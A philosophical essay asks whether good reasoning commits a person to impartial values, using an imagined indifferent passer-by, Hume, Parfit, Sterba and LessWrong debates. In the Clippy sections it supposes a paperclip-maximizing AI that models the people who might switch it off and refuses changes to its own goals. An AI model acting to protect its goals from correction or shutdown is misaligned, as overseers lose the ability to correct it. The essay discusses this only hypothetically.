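# Does Rationality in Belief Require Impartial Values?

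## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether selfishness is a kind of error. Some think that anyone who faced the facts and reasoned consistently would have to stop favouring herself, because nothing in the facts singles her out. Others think that good reasoning governs what a person believes and how she pursues what she wants, but not what she wants. The dispute belongs to both ethics and epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief.

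Vera, an imaginary actuary, is walking home on an empty road when she comes across a cyclist with a broken leg. She can see that he is in agony. She knows that nobody else is likely to pass for an hour, and that calling an ambulance would take her one minute. She draws every inference correctly and walks on, because a stranger's pain does not matter to her. She does not tell herself that he will be fine, and she offers no excuse.

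Nearly everyone would call Vera unkind, but it is much less clear that she has made a mistake of reason. If she has, someone could in principle show it to her from things she already accepts, as they could show her a slip in her arithmetic. Otherwise, other people can dislike her or pass laws against what she did, but they cannot show her anything she has missed.

### Beliefs, means and ends

Epistemic rationality is forming and revising beliefs as the evidence and logic require. Vera would fall short of it if she had persuaded herself that the cyclist was only resting to save herself the bother. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a separate kind of rationality. Thorstad, in *Against the newer evidentialists*, traces the notion to Roderick Firth, who argued in the 1950s that without it we would have to tell people to believe whatever makes them happy. Roderick Chisholm saw no need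 for a separate kind, and Thorstad sympathizes with that view. Both sides agree that evidence bears on what a person ought to believe, and Vera's case relies only on that point.

Instrumental rationality is choosing the means that best serve whatever ends one has. An end is something a person values for its own sake and not only as a means. For most people money is a means, and being free of pain is an end. Fogal, in *Rational Requirements and the Primacy of Pressure*, gives a homely example: someone who intends to make dinner, and believes that this requires buying pasta, would be irrational not to intend to buy pasta. Vera would be irrational in the same way if she wanted the cyclist safe, knew that only a call would do it, and put her phone away. She has no such end, though, so she has neglected no means to it. (David Hume is the usual ancestor of the view that reason has nothing further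 to criticise here.)

The word "rational" is ambiguous in a way that matters a good deal for her case. Fogal explains that people sometimes use it to mean responding correctly to the reasons one has, and sometimes to mean having attitudes that fit together, whether or not they are reasonable. *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. When he decides to press it, his attitudes fit together perfectly. Those who think that reasons come from a person's desires seem to have to say that he also ought to press it, while those who think that reasons come from what is independently worth pursuing can deny this.

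So the charge against Vera could be that her attitudes conflict with one another, or that she overlooked a reason. The first charge would be stronger if proved, since she could not escape it by saying that she does not care. Anyone who makes the second charge has to explain why the cyclist's pain was a reason for her.

### Three things called consistency

Beliefs are consistent when they can all be true together. Benjamin Kiesewetter and Alex Worsnip, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), describe someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. She must give up at least one of these beliefs, but their inconsistency doesn't show which one. However, an author may believe every claim in her book and also believe that the book contains an error somewhere. Her beliefs cannot all be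 true, yet many philosophers think she is perfectly reasonable.

Preferences are neither true nor false, so consistency among them means that they do not conflict. The standard example of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. We can see the conflict without judging the merits of any of the drinks. Kiesewetter and Worsnip note that the same is true of plans: two people who disagree about whether an end is worth having can still agree that it is incoherent to intend the end while refusing what one believes to be the only means.

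People also call a judge inconsistent when she fines one driver and lets off another who drove at the same speed on the same road. They mean that she has judged like cases differently, which she can do without contradictory beliefs or cyclic preferences. This complaint relies on what philosophers call universalizability, the requirement that a judgement about one case hold for every case with the same general features. The two sides disagree about which features count. Vera would want a passer-by to call an ambulance for *her* broken leg, and they dispute whether "that leg is mine" marks a relevant difference between her case and someone else's.

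### Three things called objectivity

In everyday speech, an objective person follows the evidence rather than her wishes. A juror who detests the defendant is objective in this sense if she acquits him because the prosecution has not proved its case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* treats a similar idea, faithfulness to facts, as the natural starting point.

A more demanding idea is to describe the world from no one's position. Removing the "you are here" arrow from a street map, for example, makes the map useful to everybody instead of only to people standing at that spot. In his 1979 lectures "The Limits of Objectivity" (available online from the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, 2024), Thomas Nagel traced how physics takes this much further. People notice that how things appear depends partly on the observer, so they strip out the appearances and keep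 only what any rational mind could grasp from any viewpoint, which leaves a physical world that "contains no points of view". Nagel thought this method runs into difficulties when people try to use it to understand all of reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on scientific objectivity rates the prospects of a science with no perspective at all as fairly slim.

Objective *values* are values that hold whatever anyone wants. Realism about value is the view that such values exist, so some things are worth wanting whether or not anybody wants them. If suffering is bad in this way, it would still be bad even if everyone stopped caring about other people's suffering. This differs from another common use of "objective", in which a scientist is objective because she keeps values out of her work.

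Many arguments on this subject slide from one of these senses to another. Here is a short one of the kind:

> Rational people are objective. Objectively, no one's pain matters more than anyone else's. So a rational person gives no one's pain more weight than anyone else's.

The opening sentence is easy to accept if "objective" means following the evidence. The middle sentence is appealing because it draws on the map of the world without an arrow, where nobody's pain is labelled "mine". But it also includes a claim about value, that pain *matters*, which the map does not yet contain. The word "inconsistent" allows the same kind of shift in meaning. If we tell Vera that it is inconsistent to mind her own pain and ignore the cyclist's, we seem to accuse her of contradicting herself, when the actual complaint is that she has judged like cases differently. An argument that shifts in this way may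 be repairable, but its defender has to supply the missing step and argue for it.

### Impartiality, partial concern and rational egoism

Impartiality in the broadest sense has little to do with morals. On Bernard Gert's definition, a person is impartial toward a group in some respect if her actions in that respect are not influenced by which members they benefit or harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the example of a professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee. She may be impartial among her children in the care she gives them, while preferring them to other people's children, and she may also be impartial among the job candidates. A serial killer who picks victims for their resemblance to a celebrity can be impartial with respect to their religion.

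The impartiality at issue in Vera's case is narrower and means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. If an impartial person and someone else have equally bad burns and there is only one dose of painkiller, she does not count the fact that one of the burns is hers as a reason to take the dose. The weight must be greater than zero, because otherwise a person who cared about no one, including herself, would count as impartial.

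Equal weight is also different from equal treatment. In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire in which only one of two people can be saved, Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid. Godwin would save Fénelon, even if the chambermaid were his own mother, because thousands of readers stood to benefit from Fénelon's books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on impartiality points out that the only way to treat the two equally would be to let both die.

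Most people recoil from what Godwin said about his mother. They have partial concern, which means they give extra weight to themselves or those close to them but still give some weight to others. For example, a father has partial concern if he sits up with his own feverish son and not with the equally feverish boy next door, but would lose a night's sleep to save the other boy's life.

Rational egoism is the view that each person has reason to promote only their own good. A rational egoist goes to the dentist today to avoid toothache next year, and repays a loan if her credit depends on it. Robert Shaver, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002), distinguishes this view from psychological egoism, the claim that people in fact ultimately aim only at their own welfare, and from ethical egoism, a claim about what people *morally* ought to do.

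Rational egoism is different from instrumental rationality. Suppose a soldier throws himself on a grenade because he wants, more than anything, to save the others. His act is instrumentally rational because it is an excellent means to his end. But a rational egoist has to say that he had no reason to do it unless it was somehow best for *him*. Egoism is therefore a claim about which ends give people reasons, and it doesn't follow from the claim that rational people pursue their ends.

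### Agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons

An agent-relative reason is one whose full statement refers back to the person who has it, such as "it would help me". An agent-neutral reason is one that anyone has, whose statement makes no such reference, such as "it would stop someone's pain". Michael Ridge, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, works through Nagel's version of the distinction with a phone call that would cheer up a friend. Two principles could lie behind the reason to make it, where *p* stands for any person and *A* for any action:

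- For all *p* and *A*: if *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- For all *p* and *A*: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

If the reason to call a friend is that someone will be happier, the reason is agent-neutral, and calling a stranger would be just as good if it produced as much happiness. If it matters that she is the caller's *friend*, then the caller, *p*, appears in the "if" clause of the principle, and the reason is agent-relative. Both principles begin "for all *p*", so an agent-relative principle can still apply to everyone. Rational egoism, for example, says that each person has reason to do what benefits that person. Utilitarians hold that people ought to promote welfare no matter whose it is, which is an agent-neutral principle.

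In 1970, Nagel called the two kinds of reason "subjective" and "objective". Derek Parfit introduced the current terms in 1984, and Nagel adopted them. The change helped avoid confusion, because "objective" already had many other meanings.

### Refuting egoism does not prove impartiality

We can measure a person's concern for someone else by the weight *w* she gives to that person's interest, when an equal interest of her own has a weight of 1. She will accept a loss *c* to bring that person a benefit *b* whenever *w* × *b* is greater than *c*. Someone who lives as a rational egoist sets *w* at 0 for everybody else, while an impartial person sets it at 1 for everybody. If *w* is one tenth for strangers, a person would accept an hour of pain to spare a stranger more than ten hours of the same pain, but would refuse to do so for less than ten.

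A common objection to egoism, as *Egoism and altruism* (Kraut 1998) puts it, is that no fact about oneself justifies excluding others from one's ultimate end. If this objection succeeds, it shows that *w* should not be 0 across the board, but it allows a *w* of one tenth, which excludes nobody. A. C. Ewing objected instead that an egoist must deny that a child's drowning is, by itself, any reason at all to save her. Most people find that incredible, but they can reject it and still think that they have more reason to save their own child than somebody else's.

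Some well-known positions fall in this middle ground. One is what C. D. Broad called self-referential altruism, the view that a person should care about others, but especially about those connected with her. Shaver observes that many people endorse this view, while very few believe in rational egoism. Another is kin altruism. A kin altruist may hold that she should die for her family whether or not she is fond of them. A rational egoist would agree only if dying left her better off than living on without them.

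Nothing in the story implies that Vera is an egoist. Perhaps she would give a kidney to her brother without hesitating. Her *w* would then be high for him and 0 for the cyclist, and she could accept a complete refutation of rational egoism and still walk home.

### The steps from reason to impartiality

Anyone who wants to show that Vera's reasoning commits her to impartiality has to get through the following steps, though few writers set them all out:

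1. Start from a norm she already accepts, such as believing what the evidence supports or not contradicting herself.
2. Get from that norm to a claim about value or reasons, for instance that her own pain is bad, or that it gives her a reason to act.
3. Carry the reason across to other people, so that "it would stop my pain" gives way to "it would stop someone's pain", and the cyclist's pain becomes a reason for her too.
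4. Fix the weights, so that his pain counts for as much as an equal pain of hers and not merely for something.
5. Show that if she grants all this and still walks on, the failure is one of reason. She might agree that his pain matters as much as her own and be quite unmoved.

Some philosophers shorten the argument by treating a later step as self-evident. Henry Sidgwick, for example, took it as self-evident that one person's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe.

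## Whether valuing truth commits a reasoner to objective values

Vera already follows the norms of good belief. If those norms alone could commit her to impartial values, she might not need Sidgwick's point of view of the universe. In 2013 several people argued along these lines on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence.

The debate began with a textbook example that Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 (2013) used in *Decision Theory FAQ*. A diner named Jane must choose between a hamburger, which any chef can make adequately, and monkfish, which is superb or terrible depending on the chef. The philosopher David Pearce, posting as davidpearce, objected that Jane would be irrational to choose the hamburger because she would be discounting a cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. Another commenter answered that rationality means getting what one wants and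 believing what is true, and that neither determines what a person should want.

The discussion soon moved to Clippy, or the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent that reasons well and wants only as many paperclips as possible. Clippy has no human sympathies, so if reason alone leads to impartiality, it should lead Clippy there too. A pseudonymous commenter (not Pearce, who had a different argument) offered roughly this:

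1. Clippy cannot make many paperclips unless it reasons well.
2. To reason well, it has to care about rationality.
3. To care about rationality is to care about objectivity.
4. Objectively, neither Clippy nor paperclips are special.
5. So if Clippy reasons well, it will not favour itself or its paperclips.

If this works for Clippy, it works for Vera.

### Truth as a means and truth as an end

A person can care about something as an end or only as a means, and the second premise doesn't specify which. When critics pressed the point, the commenter allowed that Clippy might care about rationality only as a means to making paperclips. That concession seriously weakens the argument. A burglar studying a bank's floor plan discards a rumour about an unlocked skylight because the evidence is thin, and he doesn't assume that the guard sleeps all night, though that would be convenient. He is careful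 about evidence because he wants the money, and that care gives him no reason to stop wanting it. Clippy likewise needs accurate beliefs about steel, and about the people who might switch it off, in order to make paperclips.

Clippy differs from someone who loves truth for its own sake. If a trickster offered Clippy a million paperclips to edit its memory so that it believed Saturn has no moons, Clippy would accept, while a lover of truth would at least hesitate. So Clippy's commitment to the evidence is conditional. But its false belief would be about Saturn, and it would have made no mistake about paperclips before or after the deal.

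A defender might insist that a proper reasoner values truth as an end. In another exchange, *Can you describe how to give an AI rationality as a goal*, a defender pointed out that some people plainly do, and added that people who appeal to Clippy could hardly object, since they hold that more or less any goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence. That seems right, but it shows only that a good reasoner *can* value truth for its own sake, and the argument requires that a good reasoner *must*. Another pseudonymous commenter, PrawnOfFate, came closer in *All of PrawnOfFate's Comments + Replies* by saying that rationality is a skill that people have to learn and consciously apply. Someone who wants the truth only when it is useful may well get sloppy. Still, people often master difficult skills for the sake of something else, as many accountants do.

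Even a pure love of truth doesn't amount to impartiality. Suppose an astronomer would give up anything to learn how galaxies form. She neglects her children on clear nights and ruins her own health just as readily. She doesn't favour herself, but she doesn't give people's interests equal weight either, because she hardly considers them. Her love of truth would lead her to equal concern only if there were a truth about whose interests count and learning it changed what she cared about. As one of the critics said, rationality requires us to believe the moral facts if there are any, which leaves open whether there are.

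### Norms of belief for someone who does not want truth

The second premise also assumes that norms of belief apply to a reasoner because of something she cares about. Some philosophers hold this instrumental view of epistemic rationality, on which evidence gives a person reason to believe something because believing it serves her goals, such as having true beliefs.

Thomas Kelly criticised this view in 2003. In one of his examples, a person plans to see a film and does not want to know how it ends. If someone blurts out the ending, she has excellent reason to believe it, even though she didn't want to know. Evidence also gives people reason to believe the answers to countless questions they don't care about. Kelly concluded that what a person has reason to believe does not depend on her goals.

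Adam Leite replied in 2007 that Kelly had conflated what the evidence supports with what a person ought to believe. The evidence may support the claim that the hero dies regardless of what anyone wants, while what the filmgoer ought to believe still depends on her ends. Christopher Cowie defended the instrumental view in 2014 on different grounds. He argued that believing what the evidence supports is usually useful, and that this would be an odd coincidence if our reasons for doing so had nothing to do with usefulness. Leite's distinction is fair, but it still leaves the instrumentalist committed to the view that the filmgoer might have no reason at all to believe what she has just heard, which is hard to accept.

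The dispute remains open, but the argument about Clippy fails either way. If Kelly is right, the norms of evidence apply to Clippy whether or not it cares about truth, and it can meet them by believing what the evidence supports, without valuing truth for its own sake. If the instrumentalists are right, the norms have authority over Clippy because accurate beliefs help it make paperclips, so they can hardly require it to give paperclips up.

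A defender could still take some encouragement from Kelly. If people can't escape the demands of evidence by not caring, perhaps they can't escape some demands on their ends that way either. But the defender would have to argue for those demands separately.

### From objective beliefs to objective ends

The third premise relies on the word "objectivity", and one critic asked the commenter to explain the idea without using the word. The commenter defined it as "Basing beliefs on evidence" and not thinking something true because one wants to believe it. Nobody in the debate disputed this. But with this definition, the fourth premise becomes the claim that Clippy's evidence reveals nothing special about Clippy or paperclips. The critic thought this was plainly false, because Clippy is the only mind weighing that evidence and paperclips are the only thing it wants.

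The defender answered that Clippy is special only *to Clippy*, just as everybody is special to themselves, and that this makes the claim subjective. "Special to me" doesn't imply "special", but facts about how things relate to a particular person are still facts. If the nearest pub is two miles from Vera, that is objectively true, even though the pub is at a different distance from everybody else. It is equally a fact that Clippy wants paperclips. Clippy can want them without believing that they are important in themselves, and a rule against wishful *belief* doesn't apply to a want.

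The rule does apply to some selfish people. A king might take the biggest share of everything because he believes that the gods made him from better material. He has no evidence for this, and he might become less greedy if he realised it. Pearce thinks that nearly everyone resembles the king a little. Each of us perceives the world as centred on our own body, and he thinks this makes us treat people elsewhere as less real. If he is right, clear thinking would make us somewhat less selfish. A critic replied that a robot is also at the centre of its own view, because that is where its sensors are, and that this involves no illusion. Egoists know that other people have minds, but they care more about themselves. Vera knows that the cyclist is in agony, so her selfishness does not depend on an unfounded belief like the king's.

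PrawnOfFate tried a version of the argument without the word "objective", in which calling something arbitrary or biased is a value judgement built into rationality itself. Teachers of good reasoning do constantly warn against bias, but a bias is a systematic departure from some standard. We call a bathroom scale biased when it reads two kilos over a person's actual weight, and we can call a belief biased because there is a truth it can depart from. Before we can call Vera's indifference biased, we need to know the right weight to give the cyclist's pain. We could say she should give it the same weight as her own, but that is what the argument was meant to prove. Calling her ends arbitrary doesn't help much either. If an end is arbitrary whenever no further reason supports it, then every final end is arbitrary, including the relief of suffering.

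### No one is special

Suppose we set these doubts aside and grant that there is such a thing as how much somebody matters objectively. Call this amount *v*. The claim that no one is special then comes to this:

*v*(Vera) = *v*(the cyclist) = *v*(anyone else)

The equation holds whether everyone's *v* is 1 or everyone's *v* is 0. So the claim that no one is special is compatible both with everyone mattering equally and with no one mattering objectively.

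We can't learn which of these is true from a map of the world without a "you are here" arrow, because the map doesn't show importance. If anything, that suggests a value of 0, and if the cyclist's *v* is 0, Vera has not underestimated it.

A defender might reply that Vera's own *v* would then also be 0, so she should stop favouring herself. That follows only if she ought to care about things in proportion to how much they matter objectively, which is a rule about ends, not evidence. If she adopted that rule, she would be even-handed, but she would have no reason to avoid her own pain or to call the ambulance for the cyclist.

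The fourth premise, which was also about paperclips, may rule out too much. If Clippy has to stop valuing paperclips because nothing in an objective description singles them out, Pearce would have to stop valuing happiness for the same reason. He would answer that happiness is different, and that anyone who has felt it knows why. But that is a claim about what happiness is like, and the word "objective" doesn't support it.

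### Whether a reflective reasoner would outgrow its drives

The pseudonymous defender also replied that if Clippy started to examine itself and took rationality seriously, it might not want to stay "beholden to a blind instinct". It might look for something higher, as people do once they have met their basic needs.

This happens to people. A smoker who learns how nicotine produces her craving may come to see it as foreign to her, but partly because she wants other things, such as to climb the stairs without stopping. Clippy wants only paperclips. It would judge any proposed change to its ends by how many paperclips would likely result, and it would make fewer if it lost interest in them. The critics can therefore consistently call Clippy's drive a brute fact and say that Clippy *wants* to keep it, though the defender complained that they said both. Clippy's desire to keep the drive follows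 from the drive itself, together with a prediction about what Clippy would do without it.

The defender's better argument was a dilemma. Clippy can't always foresee which improvements to its own mind would make it stop caring about paperclips. If it never changes itself, it stays inefficient and threatens nobody, but if it takes the risk, it may stop caring about them. The same commenter added that single-minded agents need very careful design, so messier minds are much more common. PrawnOfFate likewise claimed only that a clear majority of rational minds would come to agree.

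These may be good predictions about which minds will exist or do well, but being rare or timid would not make Clippy mistaken. One critic told PrawnOfFate that a paperclip-making machine could believe every true proposition, including any true theorems of morality, and go on making paperclips. Its goals are not propositions, so learning the truth does not refute them.

### Pearce on knowing what pain feels like

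Pearce's own argument doesn't need a shift from objective beliefs to objective ends. He thinks that Vera's picture of the world has a hole in it. Besides the broken bone and the nerve signals, there is what it is *like* for the cyclist to lie in the road, and she has not taken that in. His comments in the thread amount to something like this:

1. A complete grasp of the world includes what every experience is like for whoever has it.
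2. Modelling and predicting an experience is not enough for this. One has to feel it, or feel something just like it.
3. Agony is disturbing in itself, so anyone who feels it wants it to stop.
4. So someone with a complete grasp of the world would want everyone's agony to stop, as if it were their own, and would satisfy the stronger preference whoever had it.

Pearce's model is the mirror-touch synaesthete, who feels a touch on their own body when they see another person being touched. If we all felt exact copies of one another's pains, hurting somebody else would be like hurting oneself, and he thinks such people couldn't run a slaughterhouse. He grants that psychopaths know their victims suffer and can often predict other people better than those people can predict themselves, but he thinks psychopaths don't experience the victim's perspective as if it were their own.

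Another commenter admitted to having enjoyed burning ants with a magnifying glass. Pearce replied that the enjoyment was an error, because the brain's own opioids had made a state of panic seem pleasant when nothing about panic is pleasant. He compared this to electrical stimulation of the brain that makes everything seem funny, even one's own child drowning, although nobody would conclude that the drowning really was funny.

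Pearce also accepted the awkward consequence that if a shortage of paperclips caused Clippy anguish far beyond any human despair, Clippy would be entitled to put its own anguish first. So he is impartial in the sense that he weighs experiences by their intensity, regardless of who has them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, disagreed with the second step. In the thread beneath the *Decision Theory FAQ*, he argued that modeling the world accurately means predicting it accurately, and that an agent could do this "without having a pleasure-pain architecture". In his view, Clippy could know how badly Pearce wants happiness and why he writes papers about how mysterious it is, and never be surprised by anything he did. Yudkowsky compared this to his own experience as a novelist, since he knows exactly why one of his villains wants to kill people but feels no urge to kill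 anyone himself.

Another comment in the same thread makes the case more systematically. Suppose a mind can do three things:

- predict how many paperclips would result from each possible action;
- search for plans that would lead to unusually many paperclips;
- work out which possible minds would be good at these tasks.

All three questions are factual. Someone who connects the ability to answer them to a machine that carries out the winning plan has built Clippy. So anyone who thinks Clippy is impossible has to say that even a superintelligence could not answer these questions.

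Pearce suggested that the two sides meant different things by "understand", and he seems to have been right. For him, understanding a bat means knowing how echolocation feels, so a forecast of where the bat will fly wouldn't be enough. By that standard, a paperclip maximizer that has never felt pain is ignorant of a basic feature of the world. The three abilities don't show otherwise, because none of them involves feeling, but they do show that this ignorance need not hinder Clippy in anything it tries to do.

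It remains an open question whether anyone could fully represent a pain, including how it feels, and not care about it. One participant in the debate split this into two questions.

The first part is whether someone can feel pain without an urge to end it. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a madman whose pain feels just like ours but makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and who has no wish to be rid of it. If such a man is possible, Pearce's third step is false. Some people reply that what the madman has isn't pain. Pearce and Yudkowsky each said something that gives the other's position some support. Pearce said that certain interventions in the brain's opioid and dopamine systems can produce bliss without desire. If pleasure can occur without wanting, perhaps pain can occur without wanting it to stop. Yudkowsky doubted that a being incapable of desire could be happy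 at all, which ties feeling to motivation much as Pearce's third step does.

The second part is whether complete knowledge of pain requires feeling it. There may be another way to represent every fact about a pain, perhaps even through a quite different experience. And even if part of Clippy did have to suffer to model the cyclist, one commenter pointed out that this would change nothing unless the suffering part influenced Clippy's plans.

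Even if Pearce is right on both counts, his conclusion concerns a mind that knows everything, and ignorance is not the same as irrationality. Vera can't feel the cyclist's pain any more than she can echolocate, but she has drawn no bad inference from her evidence. Pearce admitted that, as people ordinarily use the words, Jane with her burger lacks altruism and not rationality, but he wanted to change that usage.

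If Vera suddenly felt an exact copy of the cyclist's pain, she would certainly want it to stop. But she could stop the copy by walking on until she no longer felt it, and an egoist would do that if it were quicker than phoning. Pearce could say that she would be throwing away knowledge. She would then need a reason to keep knowledge that hurts, and the only one she has been given so far is that it is knowledge.

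### Sterba on begging the question

Inquiry has other norms besides following the evidence. One is that people who argue with one another should avoid begging the question, which means assuming what they are trying to prove. In *From Rationality to Equality* (2013), the philosopher James Sterba argues from this norm that reason requires us to be moral. MacIntosh (2014), in *Sterba’s Argument From Non-Question-Beggingness For the Rationality of Morality*, calls the attempt tantalizing but thinks it fails.

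Sterba imagines a debate between an egoist and an altruist who counts everyone's interests except his own. The egoist begs the question against the altruist if she assumes that only self-interested reasons matter, and he does the same to her if he assumes that only other people's interests matter. Sterba infers that each must accept both kinds of reason as relevant, although either kind may be outweighed in a particular case.

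He then asks what to do when self-interested and altruistic reasons conflict. One could always put self-interest first, always put other people first, or compromise. He thinks that only compromise avoids begging the question, and that a fair compromise must respect the ranking of reasons within each kind. Important reasons of either kind therefore outweigh minor reasons of the other.

This would be enough to condemn Vera. A minute of her time comes near the bottom of any egoist's list, and a stranger's agony comes near the top of any altruist's. It would not make her impartial, however. In the case of the two burns and the single dose of painkiller, an important reason of one kind meets an important reason of the other, and the ranking doesn't settle who should have it. (Sterba does go on to argue for substantial equality, but he does so largely by asking what a libertarian's commitment to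 liberty implies.)

MacIntosh's main objection uses the example of rain on the moon. Suppose we have no evidence about whether it ever rains there. We would beg the question by asserting either that it always rains or that it never does. By Sterba's method, we should conclude that it rains a middling amount, but in fact it never rains there. The method also doesn't give a stable answer. If one person says that it rains a middling amount and another that it rains a little, the middle position shifts to between those two.

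MacIntosh argues that the mistake is to think positions can beg the question, when only arguments can. An egoist who believes in egoism has not thereby begged any question. Nor does a view gain support by lying between two unsupported ones. Someone arguing that it never rains on the moon can avoid begging the question by offering independent evidence, such as the moon's lack of an atmosphere. Likewise, an egoist can avoid it by finding a better argument for egoism, without becoming less of an egoist.

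Lippert-Rasmussen (2013), in *Sterba on Amoralism and Begging the Question*, offers a counterexample to the idea that giving all the weight to one side must beg the question. In a dispute between a racist, who counts the interests of only one race, and someone who counts everyone's interests equally, we can side entirely with the second person. Nobody thinks that fairness in argument requires us to give the racist's view some weight.

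Sterba compares his method to the decision theory rule of treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no evidence that one is more likely than another. MacIntosh says that he knows of no such axiom. His reply is a little hasty, since Muehlhauser and crazy88 report that many decision theorists accept such a rule, called the principle of insufficient reason. But they also report a standard objection, that the rule's answer depends heavily on how one divides up the possibilities.

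Sterba's argument has much the same weakness. Lippert-Rasmussen adds a third party, a fetishist about etiquette who thinks that all reasons are reasons of etiquette. If we mustn't beg the question against him either, then reasons of etiquette count too, and a strong one will defeat weak egoistic and altruistic reasons. Sterba can reply that he meant to settle only the dispute between the egoist and the altruist. But then his result is less interesting, because very few people have ever been altruists in his sense, who think that their own interests give them no reasons.

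Even if both egoistic and altruistic reasons count, the norm doesn't determine how much each should count. MacIntosh describes a person who can save some lives by pressing a button, but will catch an infection and lose an arm. One egoist concedes that she should press it if fifty lives are at stake, while another concedes this only for a billion. Both admit that altruistic reasons grow stronger as the number of lives rises, so both respect the altruist's ranking. To show that the second egoist concedes too little, Sterba must establish how many lives outweigh her arm, and he can't do that with a rule about fair argument. At most, his first step could show that *w*, the weight a person gives to a stranger's interests, is not 0.

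MacIntosh doubts that any rate of exchange exists. If one person ranks objects by brightness and another by weight, no amount of brightness equals a kilogram. Lippert-Rasmussen makes a similar point about people who think that their own interests and other people's both provide reasons, but that no common scale measures the two. Sterba's list of three solutions leaves out this view.

Sterba's second argument starts from the fact that egoists sometimes do best by caring about others for their own sake. A shopkeeper who is truly fond of her customers may earn more than one who only pretends to be. Sterba concludes that an egoist has to accept altruistic reasons. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that this confuses what motivates the shopkeeper with what justifies her. An egoist can approve of her fondness because it is good for business and still deny that the customers' welfare is itself a reason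 for anything.

Sterba says that the norm against arguing in a circle applies only where the two sides share some common ground. On Lippert-Rasmussen's reading, the egoist and the altruist share a desire to justify their views to each other. If that is right, an egoist without that desire could argue in a circle without breaking the norm. Someone who agreed with Kelly about evidence might similarly say that a circular argument is bad whatever the arguer wants. That seems true, but it doesn't count against Vera, because she hasn't offered an argument.

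## Whether ends can be mistaken as beliefs can

Neither Vera's respect for evidence nor the rules of fair argument commit her to caring about the cyclist. But her indifference might be a mistake in its own right, as a false belief is. David Hume thought that indifference could not be mistaken in this way.

### Hume on reason and the passions

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, set out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. ("Passion" was his word for desires and emotions generally.) He argued roughly as follows:

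1. Reason does two things. It works out relations among ideas, as in arithmetic, and it learns from experience what causes what.
2. Neither kind of knowledge moves someone who is indifferent to everything it bears on. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes.
3. Only something that could move a person by itself could hold back a passion that was moving her.
4. So reason can't oppose a passion. It can only help to satisfy one.

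Hence his famous remark that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argued that passions, unlike beliefs, can't be false. A belief is a kind of copy, and it is false when it doesn't match the original. A man's anger, he thought, isn't a copy of anything, any more than his thirst or his height is.

On Hume's view, a passion can be unreasonable in only two ways. Someone may fear a burglar who doesn't exist, or choose means that won't get her what she wants. In both cases the fault lies in a belief, and the passion ends once she corrects it. In Hume's example, he longs for a fruit he believes is delicious, and the longing stops when he learns that he was wrong about the taste.

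Hume said that a preference with neither fault can't be unreasonable, even if someone would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched. He thought it equally reasonable to accept total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater good. His argument therefore gives egoists little support. It implies that Vera's preference isn't unreasonable, but the same is true of someone who would ruin herself to cure the cyclist of a mild headache.

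Hume could also explain why Vera *seems* unreasonable. He thought some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people barely feel them and mistake them for reason. But this doesn't settle whether she is unreasonable, since anyone who thinks reason supports benevolence would also expect benevolence to feel like reason.

### Direction of fit

Hume's comparison of anger to height is hard to accept because anger, unlike height, can be about something, such as a brother's remark. A wish to see the cyclist safe is likewise about the cyclist. Hume's followers can drop the comparison and make his point with what philosophers call direction of fit. Our beliefs should match the world, while in desiring something we aim to make the world match our desire.

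Suppose a gardener believes she has six rose bushes but has only five. Her belief is wrong and she should change it. If she *wants* six and has only five, nothing is wrong with her desire, and she can keep it and buy another bush. Chappell draws much the same contrast in *Parfit's Ethics* between judgement and belief, through which we try to represent the world accurately, and choice and action, through which we try to change it.

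This explains why Vera could learn everything about the cyclist's fracture without finding anything that contradicted her indifference. But direction of fit shows only that a desire isn't false merely because the world is different. Desires may still have some other standard to meet, just as a recipe nobody has cooked isn't false but can still be a bad recipe.

### Truths about what is worth wanting

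Derek Parfit thought that there was another standard. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, objected that Hume treated reasoning as if it concerned only beliefs, when there are reasons for acting as well. A person's reason for acting is seldom just that she wants to. She reads a novel because it is witty, and she helps a man because he needs help. These facts make the reading or the helping worth wanting. Parfit suggested that a desire is therefore irrational if its object is in no respect worth wanting, and more so if its object is worth avoiding. His example is someone who wants to be in great pain at some future time, knowing that he won't enjoy it or benefit from it in any way. (Parfit used "irrational" broadly, for anything open to rational criticism, so the charge is milder than it sounds.)

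Many people who sympathise with Hume would say that a person has most reason to do what she would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly. They might add that nobody who thought clearly would prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. Parfit had a good reply. If they mean that someone with that preference wouldn't count as thinking clearly, they have built their view of which desires are irrational into their definition. If they are predicting what clear thinkers would prefer, the prediction is hard to check, and even if true, it wouldn't explain what was wrong with the desire.

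If Parfit is right, epistemic rationality may bear on ends after all, by way of beliefs about value:

1. Some things are worth preventing whatever anyone wants, and the cyclist's agony is one of them.
2. Vera has good grounds for believing this.
3. Epistemic rationality requires her to believe what she has good grounds to believe.
4. So it requires her to believe that his agony is worth preventing.

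The difference in direction of fit between beliefs and desires doesn't rule out mistaken ends, because a belief about what is worth wanting is still a belief and ought to match the facts.

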